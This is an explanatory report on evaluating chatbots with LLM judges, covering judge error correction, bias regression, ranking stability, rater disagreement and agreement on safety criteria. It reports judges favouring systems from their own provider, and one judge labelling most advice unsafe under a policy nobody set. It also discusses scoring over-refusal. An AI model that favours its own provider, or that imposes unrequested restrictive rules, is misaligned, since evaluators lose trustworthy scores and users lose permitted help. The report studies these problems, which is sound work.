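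The code that Lee and colleagues published replaces any negative estimate with zero, so the bank would see a perfect safety record instead of a warning. The bank should look at the original estimate, before the code replaces it.

Most failures of transfer produce no warning. Suppose 4% of the pension answers are unsafe and the judge's specificity on them is 0.90, but the bank still uses the old figure of 0.95. The judge flags 12.8% of the answers, and the formula corrects this to 10.4%, which is plausible but more than twice the true rate. The same thing could happen without a new topic, if a new version of the chatbot debunks more scams and the judge misclassifies the debunking as a recommendation. In either case, the bank would need fresh human labels to detect the error.

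Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the corrected rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a similar extension for judges whose accuracy varies across the data. Each group needs its own human labels, though, and the evaluator has to know which differences affect the judge's accuracy.

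### Estimating grader bias and system quality together

When several people and judges have scored several systems, an evaluator can estimate everyone's biases in one statistical model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian regression for this. Like an item response model, it assumes a hidden value φ behind each score and estimates the thresholds between one score and the next. In simplified form,

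φ = β₀ + β_grader + β_system + β_grader,system

Here β₀ is the overall level, β_grader is how lenient a grader is, and β_system is how good a system's answers are. The last term shows whether a particular grader gives a particular system higher or lower scores than the other terms predict.

The terms separate the two kinds of bias that Dorner and colleagues describe. If the bank's judge is merely severe, the grader term absorbs the severity. If the judge favours chatbots from its own provider, the last term captures the favouritism. The bank must include that term, or the model will spread the favouritism over the other estimates. If most of the scores come from the judge, much of the favouritism would go into the estimate of how good the favoured chatbot is.

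Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a researcher who is choosing between two language models. In one example, she and a judge each score 100 answers, 50 from each model. The regression shows that the judge is more severe than she is and that the first model is better, with 95% intervals that exclude zero for both. In another, two judges each seem to favour the model they are based on, but the intervals overlap, so she would need more data. The regression can also help to explain a low Krippendorff's alpha. In another example, alpha is below zero but rises substantially once the regression removes differences in severity, because the graders mostly disagreed about how generous to be.

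These examples all use simulated data. They show how to read the results, but they aren't evidence of how biased real judges are or how well the model fits real scores. The regression also measures how graders differ without showing which of them is right.

### Rankings and the choice of judge

Bias can reverse a whole ranking even when the judge is fairly accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions where the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and two better models answer all of those and some others correctly, giving them true accuracies of 85% and 95%. On the 20% that the judge gets wrong, a model is marked wrong whenever it answers correctly. The less accurate model therefore scores 95% and the more accurate one 85%.

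Real judges and systems are rarely this neatly ordered, and a judge that grades written answers can do more than compare them with its own. But in general, high agreement gives little protection. If a judge agrees with the true labels on a fraction r of cases, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement of 85% guarantees a correct ranking of two systems only if they differ by more than 30 points.

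In the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how stable rankings are in practice. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, each with one user's vote, and had five judges from three providers pick the better answer. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

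The table compares the judges with the voters. The third column gives the number of pairs, out of the 36 that nine systems form, that the judge's ranking put in the opposite order from the voters' ranking. The last two columns cover the 23 pairs on which the votes showed a statistically significant winner. The first of these gives the number of pairs on which the judge also found a significant winner, and the second gives how many of those winners matched the voters' choice.

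| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite order | Winners found | Winners that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 21 | 20 |

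The median kappa was only 0.22. Flash-Lite and Haiku still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the voters, because each system appeared in almost 900 comparisons on average, and errors that favour no system tend to cancel over that many. Other judges matched the voters' ranking less closely. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.67, so they concluded that rankings were not stable across judges. With only nine systems, τ is a coarse measure, and the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from the order of just four pairs of systems.

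The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the smaller one did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this, and a vote records only what one user preferred. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

Judges' systematic preferences for or against particular providers' systems probably explain part of the disagreement about rankings. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did. This was the largest such gap for any judge and provider, so choosing a judge from a different provider than the chatbot's would not have avoided the worst distortion. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' systems, while Haiku scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did.

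More verdicts from the same judge would not remove such preferences. With Haiku or Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough to find the voters' preferred system reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. It took at least 50 human votes to do the same on 8 of them, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to find the voters' preferred system reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

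Correcting for a judge's errors can make a good ranking worse. When Lee and colleagues ranked their six Chatbot Arena models, GPT-4.1's uncorrected scores gave the same order as the human votes in 86% of trials. Correction with 10% of the data lowered that to 46%, because each model's correction added its own random error. With 40% of the data used for calibration, correction raised the share of matching trials from 61% to 75%. Gemini 3 Flash's uncorrected scores never matched the human order, and even correction with 10% of the data raised its share to 37%.

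### Asking a second provider's judge

An evaluator with no human labels might accept a conclusion only if a judge from another provider reaches it too. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges agreed on.

All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. On its own, Luna picked a winner for 14 of the 23 pairs of systems and matched the voters on 7. Requiring either Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree with Luna left 8 conclusions, 7 of which matched the voters. Those 8 covered 35% of the pairs, while Haiku and Flash-Lite each covered 100% alone. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because they reached the same 23 conclusions, including the same one mistake.

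If the bank's two judges often disagree, the bank learns that at least one is unreliable, but not which one. If they agree, they may both be right or share a bias. A small set of human votes could show which judge to use. The evidence that replication helps is also weak, because it depends on one judge that performed badly. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing part of the results.

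### Why one vote is not enough

Judges often disagree with the human voter on the same comparisons. On the 2,351 comparisons where none of the three low-cost judges gave a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Han and Kim's *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026 by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reports results from a larger panel of twelve models that judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

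Two very different situations would produce almost the same figure, so it doesn't establish that the judges share a large bias. In one, users disagree about every pair of answers, with 60% preferring one and 40% the other, and the judges always choose the more popular answer. In the other, all users agree about every pair, and the judges choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. With a single vote per comparison, the judges match the voter 60% of the time in both cases. Ten votes per comparison would tell the two apart, because the votes would split around six to four in the first situation and ten to nothing in the second, sometimes against the judges.

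Han and Kim found two signs that voter noise matters. All three judges were less likely to disagree with the voter at once when one system was clearly more popular than the other. They also shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs of systems, where the noise in individual votes averages out. But a shared bias can average out as well. If all the judges favor bullet points and every system uses them equally often, the bias would affect many verdicts without changing the ranking.

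A scorer can rank systems well even though single votes are hard to predict. Arena trained a model on millions of its users' votes to predict which answers people prefer. Using data up to April 2026, the model ranked systems released later, and its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. It picked the better of two systems more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart on Arena's rating scale. Systems within 5 points of each other were too close to separate even with live votes. Arena ran these tests on its own product, and they measure how well the model predicts Arena users' preferences, which may differ from those of the bank's customers or advisers.

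### What to report

The bank could report that the judge flagged 80 of 1,000 answers and that the corrected rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 9% using 100 safe and 100 unsafe calibration answers. A ranking needs different supporting information.

| | Beside a judged rate | Beside a judged ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The raw rate, and the corrected rate before any negative value becomes zero | Each system's score, and which differences are smaller than the minimum detectable difference |
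| Evidence about the judge | Sensitivity and specificity | Agreement with a human ranking of some of the same systems, and any preference for particular providers |
| Human labels | How many safe and unsafe answers people labelled, who labelled them, and whether they were a random sample of the test answers | How many votes there were for each pair of systems, who voted, and how many people voted on each comparison |
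| Uncertainty | An interval that includes error from the calibration set | An interval for each difference between neighbouring systems |
| Other judges | The corrected rate from each judge, with its own calibration | Each judge's ranking, and the pairs on which the judges disagreed or found no winner |
| Conditions | The judge's version and prompt, and the topics in the calibration set | The judge's version, prompt and reasoning setting, the presentation orders, and how ties counted |

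## Telling legitimate disagreement from rater error

The bank relies on its advisers' labels of which answers are unsafe to measure how often its judge is wrong. Suppose the advisers split over six of the calibration answers and the judge flags all six. If "unsafe" is the right label, all six flags are correct, and if "safe" is right, all six are false alarms. If both labels are reasonable, the six answers don't count for or against the judge. So the bank has to find out why its advisers disagree.

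### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater changes the label on a second reading, or withdraws it on seeing a passage they had missed. | Repeat the rating |
| Missing context | Raters explain their labels with an "if", such as "safe if she has no debts". | Add the missing details |
| Vague criteria | Raters agree about the customer and the answer but read a word in the rubric differently. | Sharpen the rubric |
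| Different values or experience | Raters agree on the facts and the wording, and each still applies a different standard consistently. | None; keep both labels |

Repeat rating gives a rough measure of carelessness. If an adviser mislabels each answer with probability e, independently each time, two rounds of labels will match with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

which is about 0.90 for a slip rate of 5%. Two advisers who share a standard and a slip rate should match each other just as often. If each adviser matches their own earlier labels on 90% of answers but the two match each other on only 70%, slips can't explain most of the disagreement. The bank should leave a few weeks between rounds so that the advisers don't simply remember their labels. Repetition also misses stable mistakes. An adviser who has a tax rule wrong will get it wrong twice, so the bank should ask for reasons as well.

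Raters often lack context because they usually see one answer and know nothing about the person who will read it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with three psychiatrists who had rated chatbots' replies to mental health questions. One of them explained that raters have to picture the user: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

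In the bank's index-fund case, both advisers might say "unsafe" if they learn that the customer has a large credit card debt. If she has no debts or dependants, one adviser may still object that the chatbot never asked. Adding context settles whether the advice would hurt this customer, but not whether a chatbot may give it without checking. The bank also has to decide which of the two it wants to measure. If it is judging the chatbot's conduct, the raters should see only what the chatbot could have known.

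With a single rater, the bank can't make most of these comparisons. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) compared a judge with one clinician on chatbot answers about eating disorders, and the judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did more often than it rated it higher. According to the paper, the judge may be lenient or this clinician may be strict.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Even one careful rater, whether a person or an LLM judge, may consider more than one rating correct for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies two sources of it, ambiguity (too little context) and vagueness (a poorly defined concept).

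Most rating forms hide indeterminacy because they use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one option. With a *response set*, the rater instead ticks every reasonable option. For the bank's safety label, the possible response sets are "safe" alone, "unsafe" alone, and both.

Suppose the advisers and the judge would all accept either label for the index-fund answer. On a forced-choice form, the advisers all pick "safe" because they only say "unsafe" when they are sure. The judge picks "unsafe" because it defaults to that label in unclear cases.

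| | Advisers | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Safe | Unsafe | 0% |
| Response set | Safe, unsafe | Safe, unsafe | 100% |

The advisers and the judge assess the answer the same way and differ only in how they break a tie. Because the advisers all chose the same label when forced to pick one, the answer would look like a clear case and the judge's label like an obvious mistake. Checking the judge on unanimous answers is still worthwhile, but the bank should ask the advisers whether the other label was reasonable before it counts a disagreement as an error.

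Forced choices can also match when the underlying assessments differ. If the advisers rate only "safe" as reasonable, and the judge rates both answers as reasonable but picks "safe", their forced choices agree completely.

### How a label comes about

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice label as the product of three stages: how raters interpret the item, the errors they make, and the choice the form imposes on them. The full version, in their earlier draft *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, is

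O = F E θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who would choose each response set if they answered carefully. The matrix E gives the probability that an error changes one response set into another, F gives the probability of picking each option from a given set, and O is the resulting share of each forced-choice label.

In a hypothetical case, 100 advisers label one answer. Thirty of them accept both labels, and two thirds of those pick "safe" when they have to choose. The other 70 accept only one label, and one in ten of them gives the opposite label by mistake.

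| | "Safe" only | "Unsafe" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful interpretation | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| After slips | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| After forced choice | 75 | 25 | – |

Only 9 of the 25 "unsafe" labels come from advisers who think "unsafe" is the only reasonable label. Six are slips, and ten come from advisers who find both labels reasonable. Repeating the rating would expose many of the slips, but it would also make some of the undecided advisers look careless, because they may choose differently the second time. Repeat ratings are therefore easier to interpret if advisers also give response sets, which list every label they consider reasonable.

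The bank can't work backwards from the 75 and the 25 alone, because many different mixtures of opinion would produce them. Let β be the chance that someone who picked "safe" would also have ticked "unsafe". The share of advisers who would accept "unsafe" is then

0.25 + 0.75β

The share of advisers who could reasonably call this answer unsafe is 25% if β is 0, 45% in the example, and 62.5% if β is one half. Suppose the bank blocks any answer for which this share is at least half. It should block this one if β is above one third, but forced-choice labels contain no information about β.

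The model is weak where raters' values differ, because it uses the same E and F for every rater. A cautious rater might resolve every tie as "unsafe", while a relaxed one might never do so.

### The cost of choosing a judge by forced choice

Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a judge from nine commercial language models, using 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. They measured performance by how well the ratings served an evaluator's purpose, such as filtering outputs or estimating how common a property is.

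The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on assumptions about the human raters, at least in the method that the earlier draft describes. The datasets there had only forced-choice labels from people, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for β, the chance that a rater who picked the negative label would also accept the positive one. They could measure β for the judges by asking each model for both a forced choice and all the labels it would accept, and the results varied widely. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Most of these models are now old, but newer judges can also differ in how they break ties.

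An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can still use them. In the draft's experiments, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items was enough to estimate the missing information and select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. Response sets take raters more effort, though, and a rater in a hurry can tick both boxes to avoid thinking.

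It can be simpler to tell raters how to label answers that could reasonably be called safe or unsafe. The bank could add a third option, "both labels are reasonable", or a rule that such answers count as unsafe. Under that rule, the advisers and the judge in the first example would all say "unsafe". An "unsure" option would identify these answers only if the instructions defined it that way. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several cultures, "Unsure" is for responses that raters can't assess at all, most often because the response is incoherent.

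### Experts who still disagree after training

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study received a detailed rubric and 90 minutes of training, including practice ratings, before rating 360 chatbot responses on eight criteria, each with a five-point scale. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the criterion, so less than a third of the variance reflected differences between the responses.

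Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", which concerns how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another, Rater A, gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In the interviews, C explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

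Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. That doesn't follow, because a steady difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither had ranked any response above another. The figures fit such a difference, as one would expect from the two explanations.

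Carelessness is harder to rule out than the paper suggests. Nobody rated a response twice, so we don't know how consistent each psychiatrist was, and a bored rater could also give nearly everything a 2. C's explanation makes carelessness unlikely, but C gave it after rating the responses, and people can find reasons for what they have already done. If the explanation is right, the few responses C rated highly should be the ones that contain the reminder. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their approach before they start rating, which would make such a prediction more convincing.

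Disagreement was greatest on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and smallest on those about attention deficit disorder. The harm ratings are difficult to interpret because one part of the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, while another treats 5 as the most harmful score on the two harm scales. With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study shows that trained experts can hold incompatible standards, but not how often they do.

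### Differences between groups of raters

If disagreement comes from values or experience, people with similar backgrounds may tend to give similar labels. To study this, researchers built the *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large and varied pool of people. The larger of its two parts has 990 conversations and, by the count in *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India.

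*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) gives effect sizes from a newer set of ratings. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did, and Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds. In that case, if a woman had a 50% chance of giving a response at least a certain toxicity rating, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. If someone in the youngest group had a 50% chance of giving at least a certain helpfulness rating, a comparable person aged 51 to 60 would have a 37% chance.

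Individual strictness can easily pass for a group difference. Suppose the bank has three advisers and three customers label 1,000 answers each, and the customers flag more of them. The 6,000 labels look like a lot of evidence, but one unusually strict customer could be responsible. If people's flagging rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of k people has a standard error of at least

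10 × √(2/k)

points. That is 8.2 points for groups of three and 2 points for groups of 50, however many answers they label.

A *multilevel model* takes this into account by giving every rater and every item a term of its own. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted such models to eight datasets, including DICES. Their starting point for graded ratings was

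H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where H_ij is rater i's rating of item j, u_i is how strict that rater is, v_j is how harmful the item seems in general, and ε_ij is everything else. They then added terms for the rater's group and checked whether the model fitted significantly better and how far the variance of u_i fell.

Age, gender and ethnicity, where recorded, improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and so did the cultural region of the rater's country. Each reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. Group differences in strictness are therefore real but small compared with differences between individuals. If a bank recruited one adviser from each group, their strictness would differ mostly for individual reasons.

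These group terms capture only overall strictness. If one group objected more to gambling and another to debt, the two could flag items equally often and the model would show no difference. To look for such cases, Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into four cultural groups and counted the items that a majority in only one group would probably consider unsafe. These items made up around 10% of most datasets and 13.1% of DICES. The share fell to about 3% when they required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5.

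Some of the 10% may be due to chance. If opinion within each of two groups is evenly split, sampling noise alone would push an item past the 0.5 threshold about three times in ten. Shuffling the group labels and counting again would show how many such items to expect from noise.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to infer the standards annotators use from their labels. It fits a separate model to the majority labels of each demographic group in DICES, extracts rules that are unique to a group, and checks whether those rules apply mainly to conversations on which the groups disagree. It does not claim that a person's identity causes the difference. For the bank, experience may matter more than demographics, since a customer who once lost their savings may read a risk warning differently from one who never has.

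### Whether to sharpen the rubric

Rewriting a vague rubric can raise agreement, as it did for one of the political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated. A precise rubric also lets customers and regulators read the standard and object to it, which they can't do when it exists only in an adviser's head. The precision also makes it possible to write paired edits with a known correct label.

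Precise criteria can work on sensitive subjects too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a judge and clinicians used a rubric with named levels such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". In 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings, the clinician reported a high potential for harm and the judge did not. The reverse happened in 3.9%. Because the 4.5% is a share of all the pairs, the judge must have missed a larger share of the answers that clinicians rated as dangerous.

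Narrower criteria don't always bring agreement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) divides emotional support into three properties. On 60 doubly rated items, two experts' ratings had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for reframing the problem, but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's view.

A more precise rubric can also impose one answer to a question of values. Suppose Jafari and colleagues had added the rule that a response passes on boundaries only if it states that it comes from an AI. Raters A and C would have agreed almost perfectly, but A would still have thought the rule too strict. The score would then measure compliance with C's policy. Such a rule can be hard to notice when it seems benign. One set of criteria in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) gives credit to replies that invite a user at risk of suicide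 to keep talking about the danger. A clinician who thinks a chatbot should pass such users to a person and step back would disagree with that criterion, however clear its wording.

A vague rubric still requires a value judgment, but leaves it to whichever advisers happen to be on the panel, or to the judge's tendencies. The bank has to apply some policy when it releases a chatbot, so it may as well write the policy down. It should then describe the result accurately, for example as "93 of 100 answers met our rule on loss warnings", and record who objected to the rule and why. *Pluralis v0.1* limits a policy's scope by having raters apply a written standard within the law and customs of a particular place, though people in the same place can also disagree.

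The bank can find out whether new wording clarified the rubric or imposed a policy by asking the advisers whose labels changed. An adviser who says "I misunderstood what you meant by a serious loss" was confused by the old wording, while one who says "I'll follow the rule, but this answer is still safe" disagrees with the policy.

### A test for contested cases

Raters who disagree probably understand the construct differently if their disagreement persists after training, added context and repeat rating, and if their stated reasons or their group predict how they rate. Suppose two advisers each write a paragraph on what makes financial advice safe, then label a set of answers and disagree on 40. Their disagreement meets the second condition if the paragraphs predict how each of them labelled those 40 answers.

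1. The advisers relabel the 40 answers a few weeks later, mixed with others on which they had agreed. They now agree on 8 of the 40. The other answers show how many new disagreements the same slips create.
2. The bank adds details about the customers that the chatbot also had. This resolves 10 more.
3. The advisers discuss what the rubric's terms mean, using practice answers, and then label the rest separately. This resolves 9 more and leaves 13.
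4. A colleague who has read only the two paragraphs and the 13 answers predicts which adviser said "unsafe" each time, and is right on 11. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

The bank should treat the 13 as contested and stop counting the judge's labels on them as right or wrong. If the colleague had been right on only 6 or 7, the bank would know that the advisers disagree but not that they disagree on principle, and it should look for another cause.

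The third step can go wrong if training pressures advisers to agree. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion may lead experts to conform. The labels would then converge while the advisers' opinions still differed. The bank can check for this by asking each adviser for their private view as well as the label that the rubric requires.

A shared mistake can also pass all four steps. If older advisers learned a pension rule that has since changed, their labels will be stable, match their stated reasons and differ from their younger colleagues' labels. The bank therefore has to check any factual claims in the advisers' reasons before accepting the disagreement as legitimate.

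## Which safety and helpfulness properties one judge can score

The bank's advisers needed a second round of labels, extra details and a discussion to find 13 contested answers. Published agreement figures give an early indication of which properties will be similarly hard to label. If people agree with one another about a property, a judge has a standard to match. If judges agree with one another, the label doesn't depend much on which judge the bank picks, though they may all be wrong. Only agreement between judges and people shows that a judge applies the standard people use. Few studies measure all three kinds of agreement for a single property, and the most direct comparison of safety criteria has no human labels.

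### Six criteria and six judges

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges the same six yes-or-no questions about each answer. The questions were whether the answer refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains itself, gives warnings, and takes account of cultural cues in the request. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in response to 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the judges for the English answers, with raw agreement in brackets.

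| Criterion | Violent and criminal requests | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Safety | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Warnings | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Explanation | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

With the same judges, prompt and answers, alpha on the violent requests was 0.90 for refusal but 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. The 0.03 may be weak evidence about cultural sensitivity in general, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these requests or gave a standard disclaimer, which left the judges little to assess. On the advice requests, alpha for refusal was 0.40 because the labels were skewed, since hardly any of those answers were refusals.

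The pattern held when Google Translate put the requests and answers into five other languages. Alpha for refusing violent requests stayed between 0.89 and 0.93, and alpha for the safety of advice never rose above −0.01. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical, probably through a copying slip, but the other languages make the same point.)

The translations also show how consistent each judge was with itself. On violent requests, the judges' alphas across the six languages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for refusal, from 0.37 to 0.80 for safety, and from 0.02 to 0.80 for cultural sensitivity. On advice, the alphas for safety ranged from 0.09 to 0.58. This last range excludes GPT-4o-mini, whose alpha is undefined because it labelled all of its own advice answers safe.

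Vishnubhotla and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways that were supposed to keep its meaning. Individual judges' alpha for safety across these versions ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. But one of the ten rewrites made the endorsement stronger and another made it more hedged. A judge may be right to change its verdict when a hedge is removed, so some of this inconsistency may not be error.

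The other judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. None was among the strongest models of 2026, and one model wrote all the answers. The study had no human labels, so it can show that the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Saying whether a chatbot refused is close to plain description, and the 0.90 is consistent with that. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on making fine-tuned models safer without retraining, had a less encouraging result. It used three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, to judge whether systems had refused or complied. All three gave the same label on only 22.4% of items, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 54%. If the judges had chosen randomly between two labels, pairs would have agreed half the time and all three a quarter of the time. The figures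 also include multiple-choice tests, where the judges were unanimous more often, so they must have been unanimous even less often on open-ended requests.

Some of those requests concerned cybersecurity, where a system may withhold part of an answer. That could explain some disagreement, but chance-level agreement suggests that the judges or their instructions had failed. For some systems, the paper's conclusion even depended on the choice of judge, because the safety patch seemed to help under one judge's scores and hurt under another's. The bank should therefore test its judge on refusals too, and add a rule for partial answers to its rubric.

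*Over-refusal* means turning away requests that deserve an answer. To score it, a judge must recognise the refusal and decide whether the request was legitimate, and judges disagree far more on the second question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their judges sort requests into safe, unsafe and dual-use (open to both good and bad uses). Llama labelled 81% of the advice requests safe, while Gemma labelled 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use. If a chatbot had refused all the advice requests, Llama would have counted about six times as many refusals of safe requests as Gemma.

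Judges measure how guarded a model is much better than a program that counts refusal phrases. Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people rate how guarded models were, which covers refusing ambiguous requests and general caution. The number of refusal phrases in a model's answers had a correlation of −0.42 with those ratings, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded. Scores from three judges had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings. The bank could use one judge for over-refusal if it first wrote down which requests its chatbot should answer.

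### Safety and warnings in advice

The bank cares most about the safety of advice, which had an alpha of −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for much of the disagreement. It labelled most of the advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. It had labelled 73% of the requests safe, so its unsafe labels were mainly due to a model answering the requests.

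One judge that disagrees with the rest is enough to produce figures like these. Suppose five judges label every answer safe and a sixth labels 79% of them unsafe. Pairs of judges will agree 74% of the time, as they did in the study, and alpha will be about −0.15. The study's alpha was slightly higher, so the other judges must have labeled some answers unsafe too.

Haiku's labels on the safety of advice don't look random. Of the six judges, it had the highest alpha with itself, both across languages and across rewrites, though partly because its labels were less lopsided. Haiku was applying a policy that the other judges did not share. When the bank built the chatbot, it decided whether the model may give financial advice, and it should include that decision in the judge's instructions.

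The results for warnings have a similar explanation. On advice, five of the six judges agreed with themselves across languages with an alpha of at least 0.66, but alpha between the judges was 0.13. The paper describes the criterion in one place as whether the answer gives any warnings and in another as whether it gives enough. A judge that checks for any warning and a judge that checks for enough warnings can each be consistent and still often disagree with each other.

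Judges may also overlook a missing warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it was better at recognising suitable content than at noticing omissions. It labelled one Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings but labelled the English original safe, although the original had no warnings either. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested with paired edits were similarly weak at noticing deleted hedges. The bank's rule that the judge must quote the warning guards against both problems, because it defines what counts as a warning and makes the judge look for one.

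### Helpfulness and manner

The alpha of 0.78 on violent requests probably overstates how well judges can score helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini refused most of these requests, so a judge could label helpfulness just by noticing the refusal. On requests for advice, which GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered, alpha was 0.19.

Contreras compared judges with people on five traits, one of them close to helpfulness. He collected answers from 25 models. He had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge every answer, and 151 people rated a sample. The table shows how the models' average ratings from people correlate with their averages from the judges. The last column gives the correlation after correcting for noise in the human ratings.

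| Trait | What it covers | Correlation of judges with people | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Caution, refusing ambiguous requests | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, engaging, organising the answer | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | Original and confident opinions | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | Preambles, disclaimers, unrequested offers | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
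| Deference | Staying within the request, withholding judgment | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Deference has the lowest correlation even after correction, so noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain why it is low. With only 25 models, the 95% intervals for the raw correlations are wide (−0.21 to 0.59 for deference and 0.18 to 0.84 for guardedness), so the order of the traits could easily change in another study. These correlations are also between averages for whole models. On individual answers, people agreed only modestly with one another, least of all on responsiveness and deference.

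A judge can agree with people about verbosity while measuring something simpler. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Judges seem to treat verbosity as little more than length, which a program can count for free.

For responsiveness, Contreras also asked the models to describe themselves. Their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and comes from one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, judges share some idea of a good assistant with the models they grade, and checking a helpfulness judge against other model-written evidence would overstate how good the judge is.

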